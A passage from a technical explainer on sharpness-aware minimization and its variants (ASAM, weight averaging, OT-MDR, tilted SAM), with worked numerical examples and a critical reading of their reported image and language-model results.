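which is the SAM objective. (In the dual, the budget never binds, so the best price is zero.) Nguyen and colleagues call their new cost a distance metric, which it is not, because two moves of 0.8ρ in a row are affordable and the single move of 1.6ρ is not. The dual does not require a metric, so their theorem stands.

### One step of SAM

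Nobody can search a ball in millions of dimensions at every training step. Foret and colleagues therefore treat the loss inside the ball as a straight slope:

$$L_S(\theta+\epsilon)\;\approx\;L_S(\theta)+\epsilon\cdot g,\qquad g=\nabla L_S(\theta)$$

Among all perturbations of length ρ, the one that points along g makes ε·g largest. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g at θ.
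2. Move uphill to θ + ε̂, where ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ there, on the same batch.
4. Go back to θ and subtract ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

This takes two gradients per step where ordinary training takes one, and the second cannot start until the first has finished.

For a network with two weights and the loss L = ½(θ₁² + 25θ₂²), the loss at θ = (1, 0.2) is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 5), which has length 5.10. With ρ = 0.1, SAM scales the gradient to length 0.1, which gives ε̂ ≈ (0.020, 0.098) and a loss of about 1.630 at θ + ε̂. A linear approximation predicts only 1 + 0.1 · 5.10 = 1.51 because it ignores the increase in slope along the step. The direction is still nearly right, since the true maximum loss over the ball is 1.632.

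The gradient at the perturbed point is (1.02, 7.45). With η = 0.02, ordinary gradient descent would move the weights from (1, 0.2) to (0.98, 0.10), while SAM moves them to (0.98, 0.05). SAM takes a larger step along θ₂, where the loss curves 25 times as much as along θ₁.

The update omits one term of the exact derivative of L(θ + ε̂). This term arises because ε̂ depends on θ, and it involves second derivatives of the loss. In the example it is (−0.009, 0.044), less than 1% of the gradient. Foret and colleagues dropped it to save computation. When they put it back in an initial experiment, the results got worse, which surprised them.

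The main experiments used image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SAM cut the error of a PyramidNet from 19.7% to 14.6% with basic data augmentation. The gain was smaller, from 10.6% to 10.3%, for a PyramidNet that already used strong regularisation (ShakeDrop) and a learned augmentation scheme. SAM also raised a small network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 48.2% with ordinary training to 90.5% when 60% of the training labels were flipped at random.

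The doubled cost makes it important to compare runs of equal compute. For the CIFAR experiments Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training up to twice as many epochs (passes over the data) and kept its better result. On the larger ImageNet dataset they report errors by epoch, so a reader can match the budgets:

| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs |
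|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

With the smaller compute budget, SAM does slightly worse than ordinary training on ResNet-50 and better on the deeper networks. With the larger budget, it does better on all of them, partly because the two deeper networks overfit when ordinary training runs for 400 epochs. SAM's extra computation is therefore worthwhile mainly when longer ordinary training no longer helps.

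### Largest curvature or sum of curvatures

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and curvature alone determines how fast the loss rises. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes it: a small perturbation ε raises the loss by about ½εᵀHε. With D weights there are D perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of H, along which the loss curves at rates h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ h_D. An exact adversary uses only the first. A random perturbation of length ρ has, on average, an equal share in each. The two rises are

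$$\text{worst direction: }\;\tfrac12\rho^2 h_1,\qquad\qquad \text{average direction: }\;\tfrac12\rho^2\,\frac{h_1+\dots+h_D}{D}$$

The worst-case and average increases in loss can rank minima in opposite ways. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 25 and 1, and another has 20 and 20. With ρ = 0.1, the worst direction raises the loss by 0.125 at the first and 0.100 at the second, so training against an exact adversary favours the second. Averaged over directions, the increase is 0.065 at the first and 0.100 at the second, which favours the first.

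SAM's one-step adversary is neither of these. It always follows the gradient, so the learner can choose weights where the gradient does not point in the worst direction. In the loss from the worked step, the point (0.001, 0) is almost at the minimum and its gradient points along the flat direction. The adversary moves to (0.101, 0), where the loss is 0.005, although a move of the same size in the other direction would raise the loss to about 0.125. A learner that minimised the one-step loss exactly would exploit this. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) prove in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that such a learner prefers minima whose smallest non-zero curvature is low, which does not protect against the worst direction.

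SAM avoids this problem because its update ignores how ε̂ depends on θ, so it does not adjust θ to change which perturbation the adversary picks. This may also be why restoring the omitted term hurt performance. In the same example with η = 0.02, θ₁ shrinks by about 2% per step near the minimum. Along θ₂, the uphill move of 0.1 makes each downhill step overshoot, and the weights end up alternating between (0, 0.033) and (0, −0.033). The gradient then points along the direction of largest curvature, so the one-step adversary is nearly exact.

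The minima of a large network often form a connected surface instead of a single point. Each jump then also pushes the weights a little along the surface, by about ½ηρ² times the rate at which the largest curvature, h₁, falls. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM therefore drifts towards minima with lower h₁ when it computes each gradient on the whole training set. The drift takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 4,000 for a learning rate of 0.1 and a radius of 0.05, up to a constant that depends on the problem.

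Measurements are consistent with this. Foret and colleagues estimated the Hessian of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found a largest curvature of about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. SAM also reduced the ratio of the largest curvature to the fifth largest from as much as 11.4 to 2.6.

### Why splitting the batch matters

In practice, SAM's gradients are computed on batches of training examples, and the batch size changes what the method penalises. Wen and colleagues prove that with one example per batch, SAM lowers the sum of the curvatures. This is because when a network with a single output fits an example perfectly, that example's loss curves in only one direction, so its largest curvature equals the sum of its curvatures. Averaging over examples then gives the sum for the whole loss.

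In the two-weight example, let the loss be the average of θ₁² for one training example and 25θ₂² for the other, which again gives ½(θ₁² + 25θ₂²). An adversary that must use the same weight shift for both examples raises the average loss by 0.125. If it can choose a separate shift for each example, it raises the losses by 0.01 and 0.25, for an average of 0.13, which is ½ρ² times 26. At the minimum with curvatures 20 and 20, built from two examples in the same way, separate shifts raise the average loss by 0.20. A learner facing separate shifts therefore prefers the minimum with curvatures 25 and 1, while one facing a common shift prefers the other.

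Foret and colleagues encountered the same issue when they trained on several chips at once. Each chip computed its own perturbation from its own m examples before the chips averaged their gradients. The resulting quantity, which they call m-sharpness, is the average rise in loss when an adversary chooses the worst shift separately for each group of m examples. For a fixed radius, smaller groups never weaken the adversary, because it can still choose the same shift for every group.

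In experiments with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, smaller values of m, the number of examples that share a perturbation, tended to give better results on new data. Sharpness measured with small m also tracked the gap between training and test performance more closely than sharpness measured with large m. These results are a reason to leave the perturbations unsynchronised when running SAM on many chips, which also reduces communication between them.

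The proofs cover the full training set and single examples but nothing in between, so they do not establish that small m works because the sum of curvatures is the right thing to penalise. Two batches usually have different directions of largest curvature, and no setting of the weights can make both gradients line up with them. The proofs also assume a very small radius and learning rate, and no momentum, weight decay or normalisation layers. The single-example result requires a loss that reaches its minimum when the output equals the label. Negative log-likelihood with fixed labels has no such minimum, because a classifier can always lower it by becoming more confident.

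### The radius, and a fault in how it measures distance

SAM adds one setting to ordinary training, the radius ρ. Foret and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, scored each on a held-out tenth of the training data, and found 0.05 a solid default. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100. These radii are tiny. A perturbation of length 0.05, spread evenly over ten million weights, changes each by about 0.000016. Searching for a good radius can take longer than SAM itself. Nguyen and colleagues measured 96 seconds per epoch for SAM with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, so a 200-epoch run takes over five hours and trying all six radii would take 32 hours.

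A larger radius makes the straight-slope approximation less reliable. Li and colleagues point out that one or a few uphill steps may miss the true maximum when the loss is far from convex. Suppose that with a single weight the loss rises gently to the right, with slope 0.1, but jumps by 5 at a point 0.05 to the left. With ρ = 0.1, SAM steps to the right, where the loss rises by only 0.01, and misses the jump on the left.

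*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* raises a more basic problem. Because ρ measures distance in raw weight values, rescaling layers changes the sharpness but not the function. The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab. Suppose its one training example has input 1 and label 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. But the largest curvature at these minima is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, the adversary raises the loss by 0.0026 at the first point and by 0.125 at the second.

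The result of Wen and colleagues implies that SAM on the full data would drift from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). The curvature would fall by a factor of fifty, but the predictions on new data would not change. Ordinary weight decay would have the same effect with almost no extra computation, because it penalises a² + b² directly. A fall in measured curvature, such as the one from 24 to 1.0, therefore does not show by itself that SAM found a different function, and the evidence for that has to come from the better test errors.

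Normalisation layers give the learner another way to weaken the adversary, by letting the weights just before them grow. Only weight decay limits this growth, because the layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so doubling all the weights just before one leaves the function unchanged. After the doubling, a perturbation of length ρ has the same effect as one of length ρ/2 had before.

Kwon and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021, called adaptive SAM or ASAM, which Wen and colleagues describe as a change of metric to fix the rescaling problem. The adversary's budget applies to relative changes:

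$$\max_{\epsilon}\;L_S(\theta+\epsilon)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i\Big(\frac{\epsilon_i}{\theta_i}\Big)^2\le\rho^2$$

If the adversary changes a by a fraction u and b by a fraction v, the network multiplies its input by ab(1 + u)(1 + v). This factor depends on a and b only through their product, so the worst rise is 0.0026 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

With the same straight-slope approximation, the best perturbation is now proportional to θᵢ²gᵢ for each weight. In the worked step at (1, 0.2) with ρ = 0.1, this gives about (0.071, 0.014), compared with SAM's (0.020, 0.098). The adversary now mostly moves the first weight, because it is five times as large as the second, and the loss rises to only 1.15. A radius that suits SAM is therefore a poor guide to the right one for ASAM, and the developer has to search again.

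ASAM has other limits. It cannot perturb a weight that is exactly zero, however sensitive the loss is to that weight. Adding a small constant to the size of each weight fixes this, but makes the measure only approximately independent of scale. ASAM also handles only one kind of redundancy. When one linear layer feeds straight into another, one can rotate the values that pass between them and undo the rotation in the second layer without changing the network's output. Rotation preserves ordinary distances, so plain SAM treats the two versions alike, but ASAM can treat them differently. For example, it can perturb only the first of the two weights (1, 0), but after a 45-degree rotation both weights are about 0.71 and it can perturb both. Finally, being unaffected by scale makes a sharpness measure consistent, but that alone is not a reason to expect it to predict performance on new data.

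### Averaging weights instead

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is a way to look for flat regions that needs no adversary and takes less computation. It trains the network in the ordinary way and averages the weights from late in training. Izmailov and colleagues, cited by Foret and colleagues, found in 2018 that averaging can lead to flatter minima and better results on new data. SWA needs one gradient per step and memory for one more copy of the weights.

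Averaging the weights that training visits is meant to give a point nearer the middle of a valley. Suppose the valley floor runs from −1 to 1 and training passes through 0.9, 0.5 and −0.8. The average is 0.2, which is 0.8 from the nearest wall, while the last point was only 0.2 from one. The average's distance from the wall depends on which points training visited, whereas SAM aims for a set distance, the radius. Averaging also needs all the points to lie in one valley. In the network that multiplies by ab, both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input.

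As Nguyen and colleagues note, a 2022 empirical study by Kaddour and colleagues, first titled *A Fair Comparison of Two Popular Flat Minima Optimizers*, compared the sharpness of the solutions that SAM and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) reach. Möllenhoff and Khan single it out as the only earlier work to link SAM with Bayesian methods. Weight averaging is still the natural baseline for SAM because a developer can try it with almost no extra computation. The two methods can also be combined by averaging the weights from a SAM run.

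### SAM in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers trained on many passes over the same data. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay argued in 2022 that SAM also improves how language models generalise, and recent work concentrates on making it efficient enough for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Bi-LoRA* (2025), a paper on large models, describes SAM as the same four steps with two gradient evaluations per iteration. The last step may use AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, instead of plain gradient descent. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, on the GLUE collection of language tasks, and a version of Llama with 3 billion weights on the instruction dataset Open-Platypus.

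Part of SAM's overhead at this scale is memory. To return to θ after the uphill move, the program has to store either the perturbation or the original weights, which takes 6 gigabytes for 3 billion 16-bit weights.

The extra time depends on which layers the adversary may change. As a rough rule, a training step has three parts that take equal time: running the network forwards, passing the error signal back through the layers, and computing the gradient for each weight. Counting each part as one unit, SAM takes six units because it does all three twice. If the adversary perturbs only a quarter of the layers, scattered through the network, the first pass still needs the whole error signal but only a quarter of the weight gradients, and the total is 5.25. If it perturbs only the last quarter, the error signal in the first pass has to go back through only those layers, and the total is 4.5.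 Restricting SAM to a quarter of the layers therefore saves only about 12.5% to 25% of the time, and the network gets no protection against changes to the other layers.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular way to reduce the memory that fine-tuning itself needs. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, where A has only a few rows and B has equally few columns. SAM then needs negligible extra memory, because its adversary perturbs only A and B, but that adversary is also much weaker. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so at first changing A alone has no effect, and changing B affects only how the layer responds to the part of the input that A lets through. In a layer with 3,000 inputs and a correction of rank 8, that is 8 directions out of 3,000. The fine-tuned model may be flat in those directions and sharp in the others, which matters if someone later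 rounds or retrains the full weights.

SAM is harder to justify in pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses by far the most compute. Foret and colleagues found that extra epochs of ordinary training generally did little for their CIFAR classifiers, so they had no better use for the compute that SAM's second gradient required. A language model in pretraining sees most of its text only once or a few times, and more text usually improves it, so SAM has to beat an ordinary run on twice as much data.

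## Sampling many adversarial weights instead of one

At each step, SAM moves the weights uphill and trains the network against the one perturbation it reaches. The loss may be just as high elsewhere in the ball. Li and colleagues argue that training against a single high-loss perturbation leaves the loss sharp in other parts of the ball. To address this, OT-MDR and tilted SAM draw perturbed networks from a distribution that gives more probability to those with high loss.

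### From a worst point to a density

Nguyen and colleagues add an entropy term, −(1/t)∫P log P, which stops the adversary from putting all its probability on the worst network in the ball. The adversary's best distribution P is the tilted density, proportional to exp(tL_S(θ̃)) inside the ball, which best balances high loss against high entropy.

Suppose the adversary has found the best P and moves a tiny amount of probability from network b to network a. The expected loss changes in proportion to L_S(a) − L_S(b), and the entropy in proportion to log P(b) − log P(a). At the optimum the two effects must cancel, so

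$$\log P(a)-\log P(b)=t\,\big[L_S(a)-L_S(b)\big]$$

This holds for every pair of networks in the ball, so no other density is possible. The theorem in the OT-MDR paper gives this answer for a whole centre distribution Q. At order infinity, the adversary has a separate ball for each θ. The entropy of its transport plan is the entropy of Q, which it cannot change, plus the average entropy of its replies, so it can solve for each θ separately. (A point mass has an entropy of minus infinity. For a single network one has to drop that term and count only the entropy of the reply.)

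With one weight, the density favours higher losses, as intended. If the loss rises with slope 1 across the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, then at t = 20 the upper end is about 55 times as probable as the lower end. The average sample lies 0.054 above the centre, a little over halfway to the worst point.

In a large network, the same density hardly favours high losses. WideResNet-28-10, one of the image classifiers in the OT-MDR experiments, has about 36.5 million weights. Nearly all the volume of a ball in that many dimensions lies in directions almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the adversary gains far more entropy by spreading its samples out than it gains loss by moving them up the slope. With the same slope, radius and t, the average sample lies only about 5 billionths of the radius up the slope. Moving a typical sample up by half the radius would take a t of about 240 million. At ordinary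 values of t, exact samples from this density are practically random perturbations, unless high losses fill a sizeable part of the ball.

### Random perturbation as a training method

At t = 0 the density is uniform, and the learner minimises the average loss around θ. At each step it draws a random perturbation ε, computes the gradient at θ + ε, and subtracts that gradient from θ. This needs one gradient per step, while SAM needs two. Li and colleagues connect this case with random smoothing, an older idea from optimisation, and with noise stability optimisation, a 2024 method that explicitly penalises the sum of the curvatures.

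The noise has to be much longer than SAM's perturbation to have a comparable effect, because a random direction has only a tiny component along each sharp direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the curvatures at a minimum of the WideResNet sum to 50 times the largest one. A random perturbation must then be about 850 times (√(36.5 million/50)) as long as SAM's to raise the loss by the same amount. For a SAM radius of 0.1, its length would be about 85, which shifts a typical weight by about 0.014.

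Noise of that size also makes the gradient less reliable. Near a minimum, the gradient at θ + ε differs from the one at θ by about Hε, where H is the Hessian. The Hε term averages to zero over many draws but can be much larger than the gradient in any single draw. The difference that remains after averaging comes from changes in curvature. An exactly quadratic loss has constant curvature, so random perturbation only adds noise.

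Drawing samples from a ball sized for SAM and then giving more weight to those with high loss does not help much either. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, weighting uniformly drawn perturbations by their loss at t = 20. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, but even ten per step gave lower accuracy than their own sampler, which draws three or five and moves each toward higher loss.

### OT-MDR's procedure for one network

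OT-MDR also moves its samples uphill. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, set out the full algorithm for a single network. They call each sampled network a particle and use K of them. For every batch of training examples:

1. For each particle, split the batch at random into two equal halves.
2. Compute the gradient at θ on the first half, move a distance ρ₁ along it, and add Gaussian noise.
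3. Compute the gradient at this new point on the second half, move a distance ρ₂ along it, and add noise again.
4. Compute the gradient at the particle's final position on the whole batch.
5. Average the K gradients from step 4, go back to θ, and subtract η times the average.

The algorithm prints the same ρ for both moves. In the experiments, ρ₂ is twice ρ₁.

The two uphill moves are meant to be steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which samples from a density by repeatedly following the gradient of its logarithm and adding noise. For the density above, a proper step with noise of variance v would move the particle by (v/2)·t·∇L_S, so t would determine how strongly the particle climbs relative to the noise. OT-MDR instead fixes the length of the climb and the size of the noise separately, and does not use t. It also does not pull particles back when they leave the ball. The theorem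 therefore motivates the procedure but does not describe how its particles behave.

In the two-weight example from the previous section, the loss ½(θ₁² + 25θ₂²) was the average of θ₁² for one training example and 25θ₂² for the other. Suppose the weights start at (1, 0.2) again, with ρ₁ = 0.1, ρ₂ = 0.2 and no noise. A particle that uses the first example first moves to (1.1, 0.2) and then to (1.1, 0.4), where the loss is 2.61. A particle that uses the examples in the opposite order ends at (1.2, 0.3), where the loss is 1.85. The average of the loss gradients at these two endpoints is (1.15, 8.75), so a step with a learning rate of 0.02 moves the weights to (0.977, 0.025). With the same learning rate, SAM with a radius of 0.1 moves them to (0.98, 0.05).

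Both particles end 0.22 away from where they started. A single SAM step of that length, computed on both examples together, reaches a loss of 2.74, higher than either particle's, so in this example a longer SAM step would have been a better adversary than the particles.

With one particle, OT-MDR computes two half-batch gradients and one full-batch gradient, which is the same amount of computation as SAM. But it must compute the three one after another, and Nguyen and colleagues found that training took 36% to 54% longer than with SAM: 131 seconds per epoch against 96 for the WideResNet, 192 against 126 for a PyramidNet, and 210 against 136 for a DenseNet. With K particles, the computation is K times as large. Parallel hardware can shorten the training time but doesn't reduce the number of gradient operations, although Nguyen and colleagues say that parallel computing helps keep that number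 at SAM's level.

### What the OT-MDR results compare

The main test trained three architectures for 200 epochs on each of two datasets. Averaged over three random seeds, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Network | SAM | OT-MDR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.72% | 96.97% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet-101 | 96.20% | 96.61% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 91.16% | 91.44% | 0.28 |
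| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 82.69% | 84.14% | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet-101 | 81.26% | 82.28% | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 68.09% | 69.84% | 1.75 |

OT-MDR does better in all six rows, by an average of 0.31 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.41 on CIFAR-100. The paper's text reports gains of 0.73% and 1.68%. An earlier version of the table, without repeated seeds, has average gains of 0.41 and 1.69, so the text's CIFAR-100 figure fits the earlier table, but its CIFAR-10 figure fits neither.

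The gains on CIFAR-100 are large enough to take seriously, but they are little evidence of the effect of sampling from a distribution, because each of these runs used a single particle. The batch split and the noise vary from step to step, but within a step OT-MDR, like SAM, trains against one perturbed network.

Nguyen and colleagues varied K separately, training the WideResNet for 100 epochs with one to four particles. Accuracy was higher with two particles than with one, but adding more lowered it. If the particles are samples from a fixed density, extra samples should only make the average gradient more accurate, and test accuracy should level off rather than fall. It may have fallen because all four versions used the settings of the one-particle run, or because the noise in a one- or two-particle gradient is itself useful.

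#### The longer reach

Nguyen and colleagues set ρ₁ equal to SAM's radius for what they call a fair comparison. The second move is twice as long. The particle ends three radii from θ if the gradients of the two half-batches point the same way, and about 2.2 radii away if they are at right angles. Near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance, so along a given direction OT-MDR's adversary can raise the loss five to nine times as much as SAM's can. Nguyen and colleagues took the radii from the original SAM paper and did not search for better ones.

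There is some evidence that a larger radius alone would not have closed the gap. Li and colleagues tuned SAM's radius over values from 0.05 to 15 and chose 0.05 for CIFAR-100. However, they used a smaller network, and results from a single uphill step don't reliably predict results from two, because the second step can correct the direction of the first.

#### The noise

As printed, the algorithm adds noise with a variance of ρ to each weight. With ρ = 0.1, a typical weight of the WideResNet would shift by about 0.3, and the whole perturbation would have a length of about 1,900. Weights in the network's widest layers typically start at a size of about 0.02 under the usual initialisation, so this noise would overwhelm them. In the supplement, Nguyen and colleagues concede that noise at the printed level can reduce accuracy, and say that they used N(0, 0.0001) in most of their experiments.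 The released training commands for the single-network runs on CIFAR-100 also set the noise variance to 0.0001.

Even that is a lot of noise. A variance of 0.0001 shifts a typical weight by 0.01 and gives a perturbation about 60 long, which is 600 times the length of the first uphill move. The two rounds of noise together have a length of about 85. In the rough estimate above, this is the length at which purely random noise raises the loss as much as a SAM step. The noise may therefore account for much of the gain. (If the software treats 0.0001 as a standard deviation instead, one round has a length of only 0.6 and its effect on the loss is negligible. Anyone reproducing the results should check this first.)

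#### A fairer control

Finding the source of the gain would require running SAM with two uphill steps of lengths ρ and 2ρ, on the same half-batches but without noise, and separately running ordinary SAM with the noise added. Both runs would need a tuned radius and as much training time as OT-MDR. Nguyen and colleagues report neither run. Their only baseline in the main test is SAM with one step, the original radius and the same number of epochs.

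Longer training alone can substantially improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained SAM for as long as their own slower method, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a smaller WideResNet rose from 78.4% to 80.2%. That 1.8-point gain exceeds OT-MDR's lead of 1.45 points, although the extra training time was probably well above 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared OT-MDR with bSAM, a Bayesian variant of SAM by Möllenhoff and Khan, on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, OT-MDR reached 81.2% accuracy, bSAM 80.2%, SAM 78.7% and ordinary training 76.5%. The three baseline figures come from Möllenhoff and Khan's paper, so differences in the training set-up could explain part of the one-point lead over bSAM. The same table reports AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC is between 0.869 and 0.892 for the three baselines and 0.991 for OT-MDR. Such a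 large gap alongside a one-point gain in accuracy suggests that the two papers calculate AUROC differently.

### Tilted SAM weights each sample by its loss

Tilted SAM minimises the exponentially tilted loss directly, and its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients at the perturbed networks:

$$\nabla L^t(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mu}\big[w(\epsilon)\,\nabla L_S(\theta+\epsilon)\big],\qquad w(\epsilon)=\frac{e^{\,tL_S(\theta+\epsilon)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon'\sim\mu}\big[e^{\,tL_S(\theta+\epsilon')}\big]}$$

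Suppose three randomly drawn perturbations have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. Their shares of the average gradient depend on t:

| t | Loss 1.0 | Loss 1.2 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At t = 5, the step is already close to what SAM would do with the worst of the three. Only differences in loss affect the shares, so losses of 11.0, 11.2 and 12.0 would give the same table. If the losses were 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the shares would be fairly even even at t = 20, at 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. A good value of t therefore depends on how much the sampled losses vary, which changes with the network, the radius and the stage of training.

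Li and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a moderate t to SAM's hard maximum. The first is that the tilted loss is smoother. With a single weight θ and a loss of ½θ², SAM's worst-case loss is ½(|θ| + ρ)², whose slope jumps from −ρ to ρ at zero. The tilted loss has no such kink at any finite t, but Li and colleagues show that its curvature can grow in proportion to t, so it becomes harder to optimise as t rises.

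Their second reason is that a larger t strengthens the preference for flat regions, where "flat" means that the perturbed losses vary little. One can see this by differentiating the tilted loss with respect to t:

$$\frac{dL^t(\theta)}{dt}=\frac{1}{t^2}\int_0^t s\,\mathrm{Var}_s\,ds$$

Var_s is the variance of the perturbed losses after tilting them with strength s. If the losses around one network vary more than those around another at every strength up to t, then raising t increases the first network's tilted loss more, which favors the flatter second network. Li and colleagues state their theorem for a class of models that includes linear ones, and assume the larger variance only at t. The formula suggests that the theorem holds beyond this class, but that the variance must also be larger at all smaller strengths, which their proof also uses.

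### A sampler with most of its parts removed

Li and colleagues start from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats a perturbation as a ball rolling over a landscape. Each ball starts at a random position ε with a random momentum p and rolls towards higher loss:

$$p\leftarrow p+\beta\,\delta\,\nabla L_S(\theta+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\leftarrow\epsilon+\beta\,p/\sigma^2$$

Here β is a small step size, σ² is the variance of the starting momentum, and δ is the tilt of the density to sample from. After N such steps, the method accepts or rejects the new position at random, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated motion. With enough repetitions, the accepted positions follow the density proportional to exp(δL_S) exactly. The tilt δ can be anywhere between 0 and t, and a sample with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp((t − δ)L) to supply the rest of the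 tilt. Li and colleagues use δ = t/2.

Each sample takes at least 2N gradients, which is far too many for a large network. The practical algorithm therefore takes a single step, starts with no momentum and accepts every result. Each sample is then a small random offset followed by one gradient step of length ρ. It needs one gradient for the step and another at the point it reaches, so a training step with s samples takes 2s gradients, compared with two for SAM.

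Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened sampler does not guarantee a consistent estimate of the tilted loss. It departs most from the full sampler by fixing the length of the gradient ascent step at ρ, so δ does not affect where the samples land. This step is supposed to supply half of the tilt, but its length is the same at every t. At t = 0, the printed algorithm still takes the step and averages several SAM-like gradients with equal weights, instead of minimising the average loss over random perturbations. A good result at t = 0 would therefore not be evidence for plain random noise.

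The shortcut probably helps, because by the WideResNet calculation above, exact samples would barely increase the loss at the values of t used in these experiments (at most 100). Li and colleagues also tried taking more than one step per sample and found no significant improvement.

### How much of the gain is extra computation

Because tilted SAM is expensive, Li and colleagues included several baselines with the same running time. One is SAM with more iterations. Another, random SAM, adds a random perturbation before each uphill step, which makes it nearly the same as tilted SAM with one sample. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

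| Dataset and network | Ordinary | SAM | SAM, longer run | Random SAM | Tilted SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-16-8 | 73.2 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-100 with 20% false labels, ResNet-18 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-100 with 20% false labels, WideResNet-16-8 | 57.0 | 68.0 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
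| Textures, pretrained vision transformer | 66.4 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Textures, WideResNet-16-8 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 18.6 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 77.8 |

Tilted SAM beats standard SAM by an average of 1.4 points. Running SAM for as long as Tilted SAM closes 0.8 points of that gap. Compared with the best other method in each row, including two methods that the table omits, Tilted SAM leads by an average of 0.36 points, and it has no lead on TinyImageNet. Its lead over the longer SAM run is small but appears in all eight rows, which is better evidence for sampling than anything in the OT-MDR experiments.

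Increasing the number of samples from three to five raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.4% to 77.8%, and raised it by a similar amount with false labels. It slightly lowered the vision transformer's accuracy. None of these results shows the clear decline that Nguyen and colleagues saw with more than two particles, though they trained a different network and gave every particle the same weight.

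The baselines for CIFAR-100 are low. With ordinary training, Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 reaches 71.4%, against 76.5% in Möllenhoff and Khan's figures. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, whereas most recipes reduce it towards the end of training. A constant rate keeps the weights moving around a minimum, so a method that averages several gradients per step may gain more than it would under a better schedule.

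The radius is also unclear. The main text lists radii from 0.05 to 0.2, but the appendix gives 20 for tilted SAM, along with a setting α = 0.995 that does not appear in the printed algorithm. The two would agree if the software multiplied the step by 1 − α, since 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. SAM and tilted SAM may also have faced adversaries of different strengths. For the network from ordinary training, a table of training losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.35 and a tilted loss of 3.48, but a tilted loss can never exceed the maximum on the same ball. Either the two figures refer to balls of different sizes, or SAM's single uphill step missed the true maximum by a wide margin.

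For the text experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on tasks from the GLUE collection. Tilted SAM averaged 78.0, compared with 77.6 for both SAM and the longer SAM run, and 77.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of its lead over SAM comes from two tasks, RTE and QNLI, where SAM did worse than ordinary fine-tuning and tilted SAM matched or slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning. The reported RTE scores match fractions of its 277 validation examples, so the 1.8-point gap there amounts to five examples. Li and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs for these tasks, and they chose tilted SAM's t from five values, a setting the baselines don't have.

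## Training a Bayesian posterior against the adversary

In all the experiments so far, the learner produced a single network. A Bayesian learner instead trains a distribution Q over weights and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. The worst-case objective does not favor a spread-out Q, since some single network always does at least as well on that objective. In Bayesian training, the prior keeps Q spread out.

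### The penalty that keeps the posterior wide

Besides being a rescaled product of prior and label probabilities, the posterior is the solution of a minimisation problem, which makes it easier to add an adversary. Let P be the prior, with density p, and let τ be a weight on the training loss. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* starts from the problem

$$\min_Q\;\Big\{\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L_S(\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

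whose solution has the density

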